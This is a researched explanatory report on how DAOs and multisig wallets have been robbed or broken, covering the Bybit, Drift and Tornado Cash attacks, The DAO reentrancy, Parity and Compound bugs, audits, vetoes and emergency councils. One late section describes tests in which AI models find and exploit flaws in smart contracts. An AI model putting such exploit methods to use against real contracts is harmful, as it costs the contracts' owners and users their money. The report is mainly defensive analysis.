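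Other devices follow a standard called EIP-712 and list the fields separately. That is enough for a plain payment, where the address and the amount tell the whole story. But when the wallet calls a program, the meaning is in the instructions field, and the signer may see something like this:

`a9059cbb000000000000000000000000bdd077f6…`

The first eight characters identify the function to run, and the rest are its inputs. Software can translate `a9059cbb` into "transfer", the function that most tokens use for payments. The signer still can't be sure what the function will do, because anyone can write a program whose "transfer" function does something else, as the Bybit thieves did.

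### Bybit, February 2025

Bybit kept a large reserve of ether in a Safe wallet that required three signatures, and its staff regularly moved some of it to a wallet for daily business. The attackers first tricked a developer at Safe, which supplied the signing page, and took over the developer's laptop. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), they then got past Safe's second login check by hijacking session tokens, the temporary credentials that show a cloud provider that a user has already logged in. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that they worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid notice.

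An archived copy of Safe's page from February 19, which Elastic's *Bit ByBit* describes, already contained the attackers' script. Rivas and colleagues went through it line by line:

1. The script checked whether the open wallet was one of two on its list, which included Bybit's. Other customers' pages worked normally.
2. When a Bybit signer approved an ordinary payment, the script saved a copy and changed five of the ten fields.
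3. It sent the altered action to the signer's device.
4. After the device had signed, the script restored the original payment and attached the new signature to it.

On February 21 Bybit's signers approved what they thought was a routine transfer. Ben Zhou, the company's chief executive, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said afterward that everyone had seen the correct address on the page.

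Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server stored the original payment with signatures that did not match it. The server did not check for such mismatches until Safe added the check after the theft.

The signers had hardware devices but approved without checking the full details on them, according to an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The problem would have been hard to spot. On a device that lists the fields, the call type would have changed from 0 to 1, which means the call runs an outside program as if it were part of the wallet. Bybit's staff had approved another type 1 call in January, when they moved some tokens, so a 1 might not have alarmed them.

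The outside program belonged to the attackers. Its "transfer" function replaced the address of the wallet's own code with the address in the "recipient" input, and moved no tokens. Once the attackers had three signatures, they submitted the bundle themselves. The wallet confirmed there were enough signatures and made the call, and from then on it ran the attackers' code. The attackers took 401,347 ether along with other assets.

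Two minutes later, the attackers put clean files back on Safe's site, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that investigators from the security firm Sygnia found no break-in at Bybit itself. The attackers had stolen no signer's key, and the threshold had worked as designed. But all the signers relied on one company's web page, so the attackers could deceive them all with one break-in.

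### How a signature on Solana can last forever

On Solana, the blockchain that Drift uses, signatures ordinarily expire quickly, which gives a deceived signer some protection. Each transaction must include the hash of a recent block, and the nodes reject it if that hash is not among the latest 151. OtterSec's *Solana Multisig Security* (2025) gives the time per block as 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, so a signature is usable for only 60 to 90 seconds.

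The time limit on a transaction is too short for some honest users. Solana gives the example of a finance chief who signs in Tokyo and a controller who must approve in New York. Other companies keep their keys on offline computers and must carry the signed transaction to another machine by hand.

Solana has durable nonces for such cases. A nonce is a value used only once. The user opens a small account on the blockchain that stores a nonce, and puts this value in the transaction in place of a recent block's hash. The signature then remains valid until the stored value changes, even if that takes years. Solana's *Durable nonces* explains that the network changes the value just before it runs the transaction, so nobody can submit the same transaction twice.

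A signer can cancel such a signature only if the account's designated authority first changes the stored value. If the attacker is the authority, the signer has to make the approval useless another way, such as by removing their own key from the multisig wallet.

On February 22, 2025, the day after the Bybit theft, OtterSec warned that an attacker could collect signatures from people who couldn't see what they were signing and use the signatures later. Drift's attackers did this 13 months after the warning.

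### Drift, April 2026

Drift was a platform where people could lend money or trade with borrowed money. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could replace the platform's administrator, who could decide which tokens counted as collateral and how much users could withdraw.

The deception appears to have started about six months before the theft. The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* describes how people posing as a trading firm approached Drift's contributors at a conference, met them again at events in several countries and deposited $1 million of their own on the platform. In April, Drift gave a preliminary account in which one contributor may have infected a computer by copying the fake firm's code, and another by installing its supposed wallet app. In June, Drift (2026) announced that the security firm Mandiant had attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

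It is unclear exactly how the attackers got two council members to sign. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), written two days after the theft, gives phishing or misleading signing requests as the suspected method. Malware on the members' computers could have produced the same signatures.

Four nonce accounts appeared on March 23, two linked to council members and two controlled by the attackers. BlockSec concludes that two members had signed by then. On March 27 Drift changed the council's membership and moved to a new multisig configuration, which made those signatures useless, but by March 30 the attackers had apparently collected replacements. BlockSec suggests that the reorganization may have helped them, because signers expect unusual administrative requests during one. The reorganization also removed a delay on administrative actions, typically 24 to 72 hours, according to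 Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit*.

On April 1, about a minute after Drift's staff made a routine test withdrawal, the attackers submitted two transactions that the members had signed in advance. The first created a proposal to hand the administrator's powers to the attackers and recorded one member's approval. The second, about two seconds later, added the other member's approval and executed the proposal. The second member had therefore signed the approval before the proposal existed, so even a careful signer could not have looked it up on the blockchain.

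The attackers had created a token and spent the previous weeks trading it back and forth to give it a price of about $1. The research firm Four Pillars found only about $500 in the market where it traded. As administrators, the attackers made this token acceptable as collateral, connected a price source they controlled and raised the withdrawal limits so high that they had no effect. They then took out real assets against the worthless token in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

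BlockSec counted $285.3 million in losses, while Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* later put the figure at $295 million. The damage spread to at least 20 other projects, many of which had built products on Drift's vaults. Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* estimates that these projects lost more than $22 million.

Several firms had audited Drift's code over the years, and Four Pillars points out that the code worked as they had verified. But it also allowed an administrator to list a new token, give it the maximum value as collateral and lift the withdrawal limits in a single transaction. Fixed caps in the code, or a separate waiting period for each change, could have reduced the loss even after the attackers took control.

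### Votes that did something else

Voters, like signers, can be wrong about what they approve. Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' funds, had a DAO in which each proposal was the address of a program. Members were supposed to read the code at that address before they voted. In May 2023 an attacker filed a proposal and claimed in its description that it used the same code as an earlier, approved proposal. The code was nearly the same but had an extra function that let the attacker destroy the program. After members approved the proposal, the attacker destroyed the program and put a different one at the same address.

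Ethereum does not normally let a new program take an earlier one's address, because the address usually depends on who creates the program and how many programs that creator has made before. The attacker had used an intermediary program to create the proposal's program. The attacker then destroyed the intermediary and restored it at its old address, which one of Ethereum's methods for creating programs permitted. This reset the intermediary's count of programs created, so the next program it created got the address that the members had approved.

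The DAO's contract ran approved programs as if they were its own code, through the same type of call that the Bybit thieves used. The new program gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 legitimate ones. This majority allowed the attacker to pass any proposal, and the attacker later used one to return control to the members.

In March 2024 Ethereum largely stopped programs from deleting themselves, which closed this route. But a proposal can still name a program that fetches its instructions from another address, as a Safe wallet does, and someone may be able to change that address after the vote. Voters therefore need to check both what the code does and whether it can change.

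Voting websites can submit the wrong vote even without an attacker. In 2021 a bug in the interface of Tally, a site where DAO members read proposals and vote, recorded votes against a proposal as votes for it. Governance contracts like Compound's current one record a vote as a single digit, 0 for against and 1 for in favor. The contract cannot detect that a voter who sent 1 meant 0, and it does not let anyone vote twice, so a voter who notices the error cannot correct it.

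Each reversed vote also changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. Under Compound's rules, a proposal with 380,000 votes for and 450,000 against would fail. If the website reversed 40,000 of the opposing votes, the result would be 420,000 to 410,000, and the proposal would pass. The reversed votes would also bring the total in favor above the required quorum of 400,000.

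### Which defenses would have worked

| Defense | Bybit | Drift | Tornado Cash | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding the action on a separate device | Yes, if signers refused any mismatch | Possibly | Only if voters caught the extra function | Yes |
| Comparing hashes by voice | Yes, with a hash computed elsewhere | Possibly | No | Yes, but impractical |
| Independently written software | Yes | Possibly | No | Yes |
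| Expiring signatures | No | Harder, but still possible | No | No |
| A delay before execution | Yes, if someone was watching | Yes, if someone was watching | No | Only if someone could cancel |

**Decoding on a separate device.** Bybit's signers could have caught the fraud without understanding the instructions field. They expected to send ether to a wallet they knew, but a separate device that listed the fields would have shown an amount of zero and an unfamiliar address. A strict rule to refuse any action that differs from the written plan would have stopped the theft. Signers who only looked for anything suspicious might still have approved it, because the function was called "transfer" and the staff had approved that type of call before.

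At Drift, the first member's transaction contained the change of administrator, so a device able to decode it could have revealed the plan. The second member's transaction only referred to a proposal. That member would also have needed a rule against approving proposals that are not yet on the blockchain.

Rivas and colleagues expect signers to keep signing blindly and advise companies to plan for it. They would have given Bybit a simpler wallet that could send ether and tokens but could not run outside code as its own. Devices could then have shown each payment in plain terms, and the action that replaced the wallet's code would have been impossible even if every signer had approved it without looking. A company that keeps its Safe wallet could get much of the same protection by adding a guard that rejects calls to run outside code in this way.

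**Comparing hashes by voice.** Comparing hashes on a call helps only if someone enters the agreed payment on a separate computer, works out the hash there and reads it to the signers, who compare it with their own screens. If Bybit's three signers had only read their devices' hashes to one another, the hashes would have matched, because the theft required all three to sign the same malicious action. OtterSec points to a free tool that can check the hashes of Safe transactions. A voice call is safer than a group chat, where an intruder could replace the correct hash with the malicious one.

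The signers also have to compare the whole hash. If they check only the first four and last four characters, an attacker can keep changing an unimportant field until those eight match. Each character has 16 possible values, so this takes about 4.3 billion (16^8) attempts, which a good computer can make in minutes.

**Independently written software.** If one of Bybit's three signers had used a program not written by Safe, that signer would probably have signed the real payment, leaving the attackers one signature short. The program could also have detected that the earlier signatures did not match the payment on Safe's server. This assumes that the attackers, who had access to Safe's cloud account, would not also have altered the server's data. For full protection, the number of signers using any one program has to stay below the threshold.

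Whether an independent check would have helped at Drift depends on how the attackers deceived the members. Different software on an infected computer might not have helped, but a clean second computer probably would have. Tally's voters could have caught the wrong digit with any independent program that decoded their vote before they sent it.

Expiring signatures would have made no difference at Bybit, because the attackers used the signatures as soon as they had enough. Drift's attackers kept theirs for up to two days. With ordinary Solana signatures, which expire after 90 seconds, they would have had to submit the first member's approval within that time, putting the proposal on the blockchain for everyone to see. They would then have needed to deceive the second member before anyone noticed, which is harder but not impossible.

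OtterSec's procedure for signers who can't trust their screens relies on signatures expiring. The signers first make sure that none of them has a nonce account. One of them signs and submits the transaction, and everyone waits two minutes so that any other signature that person may have given expires. If nothing unexpected has appeared on the blockchain, the next person signs. An attacker who tricks the first signer gets one approval, and the others see it before they add theirs.

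However, OtterSec's sample code looks only for nonce accounts whose authority is the signer. It would miss an account that an attacker opens under their own authority, which the attacker can use by adding their own signature to the transaction.

Solana may remove durable nonces. EconoTimes' *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027* (2026) describes a draft from November 2026 that would require every transaction to use a recent block's hash. The draft's stated purpose is to simplify the network's rules, which have caused bugs, rather than to prevent another incident like the one at Drift. Custodians and exchanges that sign offline would have to find another method.

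Four Pillars recommends a delay of at least 48 hours before changes to a platform's most important settings take effect. At Drift, that would have given all five members, including the two who had signed, two days to notice that the platform was about to get a new administrator. Drift rarely changed administrators, so the delay would have caused little disruption.

Delaying every payment would have been a nuisance for an exchange like Bybit, but Bybit could have delayed only the special type of call. Its staff were expecting a transfer and would probably have investigated when the ether did not arrive. But a delay helps only if someone checks what is pending. The Term Labs proposal was public for six days, and nobody stopped it.

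A delay would not have saved Tornado Cash, because the attacker could have swapped the program in the last minute of the wait, after everyone had read the old one. The contract itself has to check that it is running the approved code. It could store a hash of the program when someone files the proposal, compute the hash again just before execution, and stop if the two differ.

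## Bugs in the code that enforces decisions

Bybit's signers approved the wrong action, but the wallet's code counted their signatures correctly. When the code has a bug, careful signers and voters may not help. A bug can let an outsider take the money without anyone's approval, leave the group unable to act, or make the program carry out a sound decision incorrectly.

### The DAO, June 2016

The DAO was an early crowdfunded investment fund on Ethereum. Members who wanted to leave could split off into a new "child" fund and take their share of the ether. On June 17, 2016, an attacker used this exit to take about $50 million in ether.

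The code updated a departing member's balance only after it had paid out. Suppose the fund holds 1,000 ether and the attacker is entitled to 10:

1. The attacker asks to leave. The code looks up the attacker's balance, 10, and moves 10 ether to the child fund.
2. The code then sends the attacker a small reward. The attacker's account is a smart contract, which can run its own code when a payment arrives.
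3. That code asks to leave again. The first request hasn't finished, so the balance is still 10 and another 10 ether moves.
4. After 30 rounds the attacker stops. The code finishes all 30 requests and sets the balance to zero 30 times.

The attacker has now taken 300 ether with a balance of 10. This is called reentrancy, because the attacker re-enters the program before it has finished. The usual fix is to set the balance to zero before paying, so that a second request pays out nothing.

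Ethereum's limit on nested calls restricted the attacker to about 30 rounds at a time. *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (Daian, 2016) explains that the attacker got around this by moving the tokens to a second account just before the requests finished. The code then set the balance of an already empty account to zero, and the attacker moved the tokens back and started again.

Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) notes that an audit of Ethereum's underlying system had already identified the problem. The DAO's developers had written a repair for the function that paid rewards, but Daian found that it would not have stopped the theft. The repaired function would still have called the attacker's code, even when paying it zero, and that call was enough to let the attacker re-enter the exit function. Daian suggests that reviewers probably missed the flaw because they tend to check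 functions one at a time.

The child fund could not pay anything out for 27 days, which gave Ethereum's participants time to agree on the software change that reversed the theft.

### Parity's first bug, July 2017

Parity, a software company, offered a multisig wallet that, like Safe's, had a small contract for each group and one shared program with most of the code. The small contract passed any instruction it had no function for to the shared program, whose code then ran as if it were part of the wallet.

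The shared program had a function, `initWallet`, that set a wallet's list of owners and was needed only once, when the wallet was created. But Solidity, the programming language, let anyone call a function unless the programmer restricted it, and nobody had restricted this one. An attacker sent wallets an `initWallet` instruction containing the attacker's own address. The wallets passed it to the shared program, which made the attacker their owner. The attacker then withdrew the money.

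According to Hacking Distributed's *An In-Depth Look at the Parity Multisig Bug* (2017), one such pair of calls cost 60 cents in fees and took 26,793 ether, then worth about $6.1 million. In all, the attacker took 153,037 ether from three projects. Volunteers then used the same flaw to empty the remaining vulnerable wallets before attackers could, and promised to return the ether and other tokens, worth about $150 million, to their owners.

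Requiring more signatures would not have helped, because the attacker replaced the people whose signatures counted. Ordinary testing might also have missed the bug, because the function worked as intended and the mistake was that outsiders could call it.

Hacking Distributed's *Parity's Wallet Bug is not Alone* (2017) recounts that a developer had fixed a similar mistake in another company's multisig wallet a year earlier. In July 2022 an attacker exploited another setup-code bug, this time in the music-streaming project Audius, and took control of its DAO and $6.1 million in governance tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues report that a response team used the same bug to regain control within hours.

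### Parity's frozen wallets, November 2017

Parity changed `initWallet` so that it would not run on a wallet that already had owners. The change protected the wallets, but the shared program was also a contract with its own address, and nobody had given it owners.

On November 6, 2017, a user called devops199 ran `initWallet` on the shared program itself, became its owner, and then called a function meant for retiring old wallets, which destroyed the program. "I accidentally killed it," the user wrote in a GitHub report titled *anyone can kill your contract*. Some of the people who lost access to their money thought the user had destroyed the program deliberately.

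All the wallets that relied on the program were passing instructions to an address with no code. Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago* quotes Parity's count of 587 wallets holding 513,774.16 ether, worth about $170 million at the price a week later. The owners still had their keys, but they could not move the money even if they all signed.

The bug survived partly because Parity, as a precaution, kept its code close to a version that had been audited. Developers from the Ethereum Foundation, Parity and elsewhere had audited the original wallet as a single contract. When Parity later split it in two, it changed as little as possible. The shared program therefore kept a setup function and a self-destruct function, which only a real wallet needed. In August a contributor had recommended a change that would have fixed the bug, but Parity thought the change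 was only a convenience and put it off until a regular update.

Patrick McCorry, a cryptocurrency researcher, told Fortune (2017) that only a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's rules, could restore the program. CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune* describes a 2018 proposal for such a fork for the Parity wallets alone, but Ethereum's participants did not adopt it.

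### Yam Finance, August 2020

Yam Finance launched on August 11, 2020, without an audit, and attracted hundreds of millions of dollars in deposits within two days. Its YAM token was meant to stay near $1. A scheduled adjustment increased the token supply when the price was above that target and reduced it when the price was below.

Yam's code calculated the new supply by multiplying the original supply by a scaling factor. Ethereum programs work in whole numbers, so the code stored a factor of 1.5 as 1.5 × 10^18 and needed to divide the product by 10^18. The corrected line published by CertiK (2020) shows that the code left out that division.

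Suppose there were 1 million tokens and the factor was 1.5. The supply should have become 1.5 million, but the code recorded 1.5 × 10^24. If the next adjustment created new tokens equal to a tenth of the recorded supply, it would add 1.5 × 10^23. Many of the excess tokens went into the DAO's reserve, where nobody could vote with them, but they still counted toward the supply used to calculate the quorum. A proposal would need about 6 × 10^21 votes to meet a 4% quorum, but the holders would have only 1.5 million.

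The developers found the bug on the evening of August 12, about 14 hours before the next adjustment. The Block's *YAM token's market cap collapses by more than 90% within minutes* (2020) describes how they rallied holders to delegate votes for a repair. The holders submitted a proposal in time, but security experts then concluded that the bug would make the repair fail. The DAO could no longer pass anything, and $750,000 in its treasury was permanently locked.

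A quorum set as a share of the token supply works only if the code records the supply correctly. Yam could have recovered if its rules had included another way to repair the contract, although whoever controlled that method could have misused it.

### Compound's Proposal 62, September 2021

On September 29, 2021, Compound's timelock executed Proposal 62, which token holders had approved by 729,781 votes to none. The good-faith proposal let the DAO set separate COMP rewards for lenders and borrowers, and it fixed an older bug. Several members had vetted it, according to Tally's newsletter, and Rekt reports that Compound Labs, the company that first built the service, had reviewed the code.

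Compound calculated a lender's reward as

reward = (M − U) × B,

where M is a running total of the rewards per unit deposited in that market, U is the value of M when the lender last received credit, and B is the lender's deposit. M started at a very large number instead of zero. For a lender without a recorded U, the code was supposed to use the same starting number.

If the starting number is 1,000, M is still 1,000 and a lender has deposited 5 units, the reward should be (1,000 − 1,000) × 5 = 0. But the code filled in the missing U only if M was greater than 1,000. In six markets M equaled the starting number, so U remained zero for some lenders. In this example, the code would credit them (1,000 − 0) × 5 = 5,000. The programmer Kurt Barry summed up the bug as two places where the code used ">" instead of ">=". BlockSec (2021) traced one user who received about 4,467 COMP, worth about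 $1.3 million, in a single transaction.

Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said in The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* that nobody could switch the payments off. Any change had to go through the usual review, vote and timelock, which took at least seven days according to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*.

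Within hours, a member proposed suspending the rewards. The proposal passed, but the member canceled it because it would have broken other services that collected COMP for their users. A narrower repair took effect on October 8. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reports that users had returned 163,000 wrongly claimed COMP by mid-October, while about 200,000, worth some $60 million, were still missing. Leshner had first put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, the amount in the contract that paid the rewards, but more flowed into the contract from a reserve while the DAO was waiting.

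The wait before execution did not help, because voters didn't recognize the change as harmful until it was in force, and the delay then held up its removal. A later proposal was designed to cancel excess rewards that users had not yet claimed. It could only record who owed what for COMP that users had already claimed.

### Miscounted votes

Some of the worst errors in governance contracts are in how they count votes. In April 2019, OpenZeppelin (2019) found one in Maker's voting contract, which held more than $100 million in tokens. Maker's voters choose lists of proposals, and the contract identifies each list by its hash. The contract let people vote for a hash before anyone had registered the corresponding list. Such a vote added nothing to any proposal's total, but the contract still subtracted it if the voter later switched.

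With 100 tokens, an attacker could have done this:

| Event | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker votes for the hash of an unregistered list containing A | 0 | 0 |
| Others register the list and put 150 tokens behind it | 150 | 0 |
| The attacker switches to B | 50 | 100 |

B wins, although A has more supporters. A's voters also cannot withdraw all their tokens, because the contract subtracts each withdrawal from A's count, which cannot go below zero. After they withdraw the first 50 tokens, the other 100 are stuck. Maker replaced the contract before anyone exploited the flaw.

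Statemind's *KP3R Vulnerability Report* describes a related error at Keep3r Network, in a contract that used votes to divide rewards. When holders voted again, the contract could fail to subtract their earlier vote, so someone with few tokens could build up a large vote total by voting repeatedly. Feichtinger and colleagues list this among errors in DAOs' vote counting, but nobody could have used it to pass a proposal, because Keep3r handled proposals in a separate contract. MixBytes' *DAO Voting Vulnerabilities* shows that this second contract blocked repeat votes.

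Developers still make this kind of mistake. According to CodeHawks' *Core Contracts* (2025), an entrant in a review contest found that a project's contract did not reduce voters' remaining power after they voted. A holder with 100 votes could have given all 100 to each of five reward pools, casting 500 votes.

A 2023 audit of governance code by the company Agora found that certain proposals passed as soon as the votes in favor reached the quorum, regardless of the votes against. With a quorum of 400,000, such a proposal could pass with 410,000 votes for and 900,000 against.

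### What audits miss

Reviewers caught all four of these counting errors, apparently before anyone exploited them, which is a good argument for audits. But *Yearn*, ChainSecurity's audit of another DAO's voting code, states that audits are limited in time and "cannot uncover all vulnerabilities".

An audit also covers only the version the auditors saw. This was the issue in Beanstalk's dispute with its auditor, Omniscia. In a public meeting after the theft, the lead developer said the team didn't consider Omniscia's report "a genuine account of what occurred". If auditors publish a hash of the exact code they reviewed, anyone can check whether the deployed code matches it, without relying on either side's word. A DAO could also have its contract reject any upgrade whose hash is not on a list of audited versions, though someone would have to control the list.

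Matching hashes would not have protected Parity's users from a misjudged warning, or Compound's from a mistake that several reviewers missed. A design can also be unsafe even when the hashes match, as with Beanstalk, whose emergency function worked as written when it counted borrowed votes.

### Reusing tested code

Code that has held large sums for years has in effect passed a much longer test than an audit, because thieves have had a strong incentive to look for flaws. Most DAOs are therefore probably safer using a standard governance contract than writing their own.

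But widely used code can also have bugs, and many projects then share them. Until version 4.8.3, OpenZeppelin's library had a flaw in some versions of its proposal code, according to Miggo's *CVE-2023-30542*. A proposal contains a list of functions to call and a list of inputs for them, and the code did not check that the lists were equally long. If there were more inputs than functions, the code ignored the extra inputs, so the proposal could execute differently from what its author had submitted. OpenZeppelin fixed the library, but the fix does not change contracts that projects have already deployed.

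Feichtinger and colleagues also know of at least two thefts that resulted from combining code from different projects. Each piece of code may have been safe in its original project but relied on something that the new one lacked.

Separate copies of a program are safer in one respect than a single shared copy, because one call cannot disable them all. The 587 Parity wallets shared one copy because this made each new wallet cheaper to create, and this allowed devops199 to freeze them all with one call.

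### Machine-checked proofs

Testing tries a program on some inputs, whereas a machine-checked proof covers all of them. Developers first state a property mathematically. For The DAO, it could have been that no member ever withdraws more than their share. Software then checks whether any sequence of calls can violate the property, including calls that re-enter the program before an earlier call has finished. It may find a proof, a sequence that violates the property, or neither.

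For The DAO, a check of this kind would probably have found the attacker's sequence. At Compound, developers could have stated that a lender is owed nothing if the market's running total has not moved, and the faulty comparison would have violated this rule immediately. Less complete methods can also find many bugs. One is symbolic analysis, which follows the possible paths through a program without trying each input separately. A couple of weeks before devops199 called Parity's unprotected self-destruct function, Mueller, who builds symbolic analysis tools, had written about using the method to find such functions.

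A proof covers only the properties that someone has stated. After Parity's July repair, someone could have proved that an outsider can never replace the owners of a working wallet, and this would have remained true even after the wallets froze in November. To catch the November bug, the developers would have had to check a different property, such as that enough signers can always make a payment, and to model the shared program as a contract that someone could destroy. People tend to think of theft first, so they more easily forget to check that signers can still act.

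The stated property can also be wrong. A proof would have exposed the mismatch between Compound's written quorum and its code, but the developers would still have had to decide which version they wanted. No proof about Drift's contracts could have shown that its council members understood what they were signing.

### Spending limits

A spending limit can reduce the losses from a bug that nobody has found. If the toy version of The DAO had been limited to paying out 2% of its money a day, the attacker would have taken 20 ether on the first day instead of 300, and the members would have had time to respond. The program has to add each payment to the day's total before sending it. Otherwise, an attacker can re-enter and get past the limit the same way as before.

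For this reason, the limit is best kept in a separate contract with its own simple count. Compound had something close to this by accident, because most of its reward tokens were in a reserve rather than in the faulty contract. The separation worked only partly, since the reserve kept refilling that contract.

Feichtinger and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, an "escape hatch" that holds outgoing payments for a period such as 24 hours and reverses them if they break a stated rule. The rules are hard to write, and an honest group would have to wait out the delay for every payment. Neither a limit nor an escape hatch helps when money is frozen, as Parity's and Yam's was, and a badly written limit could itself freeze money.

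### AI systems that look for flaws

Until recently, finding an unknown flaw in a contract took a skilled person or a tool built for one kind of bug. General AI models can now do it cheaply. In *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025), Anthropic reported a test of ten models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The models worked on a simulated copy of the blockchain and had to end with more money than they started with. Together they succeeded on 207 contracts. Their training data may have included some of these attacks, but they also succeeded on 19 of 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after March 2025, too recently for most of the models to have learned about them.

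Two of the models then searched 2,849 newly deployed contracts with no known flaws. They found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in the simulation. One was in a function that should only have calculated a number, but the developer had forgotten to mark it as read-only, so anyone could use it to increase their own balance. A similar missing marker also exposed Parity's wallets in 2017. The search cost $3,476 with OpenAI's GPT-5, or about $1.22 per contract.

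An attacker would have profited by $218 on that search. Someone who reported the flaws for a reward of 10% of the money at risk would have received $369, for a net loss of about $3,100. Gervais and Zhou (2025) found the same imbalance with their own system in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*. They calculated that if one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, scanning becomes profitable for an attacker when a flaw is worth $6,000, but for a defender who depends on rewards only when it is worth $60,000.

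These figures are for 2025 models, and newer ones are much better. *EVMbench* (2026), a test by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, uses flaws from 40 past audits. GPT-5 exploited about a third of the flaws it was given, and a model released about half a year later exploited around 70%. The models did worse when they had to find every flaw in a program, and sometimes stopped after the first. That is a bigger problem for defenders, because an attacker needs only one flaw.

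Defenders can act first by running the same models on their code before deploying it, when a repair costs almost nothing. At about a dollar per contract, they have little excuse not to. Old contracts are harder to protect, especially those that nobody can change or that only a slow vote can repair.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues studied 181 incidents in blockchain finance between 2018 and 2022 and found that 56% of the attacks took more than one transaction, which gave defenders some time to respond after an attack began. But a DAO like Compound has to publish a repair days before it can take effect. Anyone can give that repair to an AI model and ask what flaw it fixes, so attackers may learn from the proposal how to steal the money while members are still voting on it.

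## Delays, vetoes and emergency intervention

Compound needed nine days to stop the faulty rewards of Proposal 62 because its rules gave nobody the power to interrupt them. Many other projects let someone intervene. A vetoer can cancel an approved action before it takes effect, and some groups can also freeze or take back money after a theft. The holders of these powers can misuse them, so people have argued since 2016 about whether a system that includes them is still code-enforced.

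### Vetoers

Pahari and colleagues reviewed the 28 incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues collected and counted ten in which attackers acquired tokens to win a vote. Five of these attacks failed, and in each case a trusted party could cancel the proposal or refuse to carry it out. The other five succeeded. Yuan Finance had a trusted party with veto power who did not use it, and the other four DAOs apparently had no such party.

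| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could cancel or refuse | 5 | 1 |
| Nobody could | 0 | 4 |

If vetoers made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about 1 time in 42. But the count does not seem to include Indexed Finance, which had no vetoer but whose voters narrowly defeated the first takeover attempt. Adding that case would raise the chance to about 1 in 15. DAOs with vetoers may also be better run in other ways.

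Of the 48 large DAOs in the same study, 15 had no such oversight. All 15 must be among the 24 that vote on-chain, because the others rely on signers who can refuse to act. Therefore, most of the DAOs whose votes take effect automatically had nobody who could stop a malicious vote.

Nine on-chain DAOs let the proposer cancel. This helps when an honest proposer finds a mistake, but an attacker won't cancel their own proposal.

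A veto can also override the voters. At Venus, a lending service, most of the votes cast supported a proposal to take control of the treasury, but the vetoer canceled it and the treasury stayed intact. A vetoer could use the same function to block an honest reform, because the contract does not check the reason for a veto.

### ENS and its expiring veto

The DAO that runs ENS, a naming system for Ethereum accounts, tried to limit this risk. Its treasury was large compared with the number of people who voted, so in 2024 it created a council of eight members, any four of whom could cancel a proposal waiting in the timelock. ENS DAO explains that the council could not propose or change anything, and that from July 24, 2026, anyone could call a function that permanently removed its veto.

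That expiry date was public, so an attacker could have waited for it, removed the veto and then started a takeover. The Defiant's *ENS DAO votes to seat new Security Council* (2026) describes a month-long fight over who should hold the veto, after the project's founder blocked a renewal of the council. In July the DAO elected a new council with a term ending in July 2028.

The new council needs five signatures instead of four to block a proposal, and members who exceed their mandate can lose their seats, according to ENS DAO (2026). The higher threshold makes it harder for a few members to block an honest proposal, but a malicious one can now get through if four members are absent, rather than five.

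### Arbitrum's elected council

Arbitrum is a network built on top of Ethereum that processes transactions more cheaply and records the results there. Its Security Council can do much more than cancel proposals. Under Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, the council's 12 elected members can change the network's software if nine of them sign. The constitution provides three ways to make such a change:

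| | Who approves | Wait after approval | Usual minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAO proposal | Token holders | About 18 days | 42 days |
| Routine council action | 9 of 12 members | About 18 days | 18 days |
| Emergency council action | 9 of 12 members | None | None |

The 42 days include the wait, a week-long poll, three days' notice and two weeks of voting. Routine council actions once needed seven signatures. According to the proposal on Tally, the DAO raised the threshold to nine to meet the standards of L2BEAT, which rates how far such networks still depend on trusted people.

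The council may skip the wait only in "a true security emergency", and it must publish a report afterward. But nine signatures are enough to trigger the change, so the members themselves decide what counts as an emergency.

Token holders elect half the council each year. During the last two weeks of an election, the weight of new votes falls linearly from full to zero. The constitution recommends that no more than three members come from one organization. This would keep any single organization from having a veto, since four members can deny the others a ninth signature.

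Token holders can remove a council member if enough people take part and five-sixths of the votes cast favor removal. They can also abolish the council, but that normally takes at least 42 days. Elections let token holders replace a negligent council but are too slow to stop a hostile one, because nine dishonest members, or a thief with nine keys, could change the software immediately.

The council's speed has been useful. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes a repair that took two hours and seven minutes from the first notice to the members. In May 2026 the council repaired the timelock contract in less than three days, according to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). Arbitrum's bridge has the right to queue proposals in that contract, and a flaw made it possible to give up that right. Without that right, the DAO's approved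 proposals presumably could not have taken effect on Ethereum. Fixing either problem through an ordinary proposal would have left it visible to attackers for weeks.

### The Ethereum fork of 2016

Ethereum had no security council when an attacker robbed The DAO. Developers instead wrote a new version of the software that Ethereum's nodes run. It moved the fund's ether, including what the attacker had taken, to a contract from which members could withdraw it. This did not require the attacker's signature, because the software changed the ledger directly. Each node's operator had to decide whether to install the new version.

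Most did so in July 2016. A minority refused and kept running the old ledger, now known as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was not reversed. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, puts the theft at about 3.6 million ether, a third of the fund's capital, and says that Ethereum Classic never gained a following comparable to Ethereum's.

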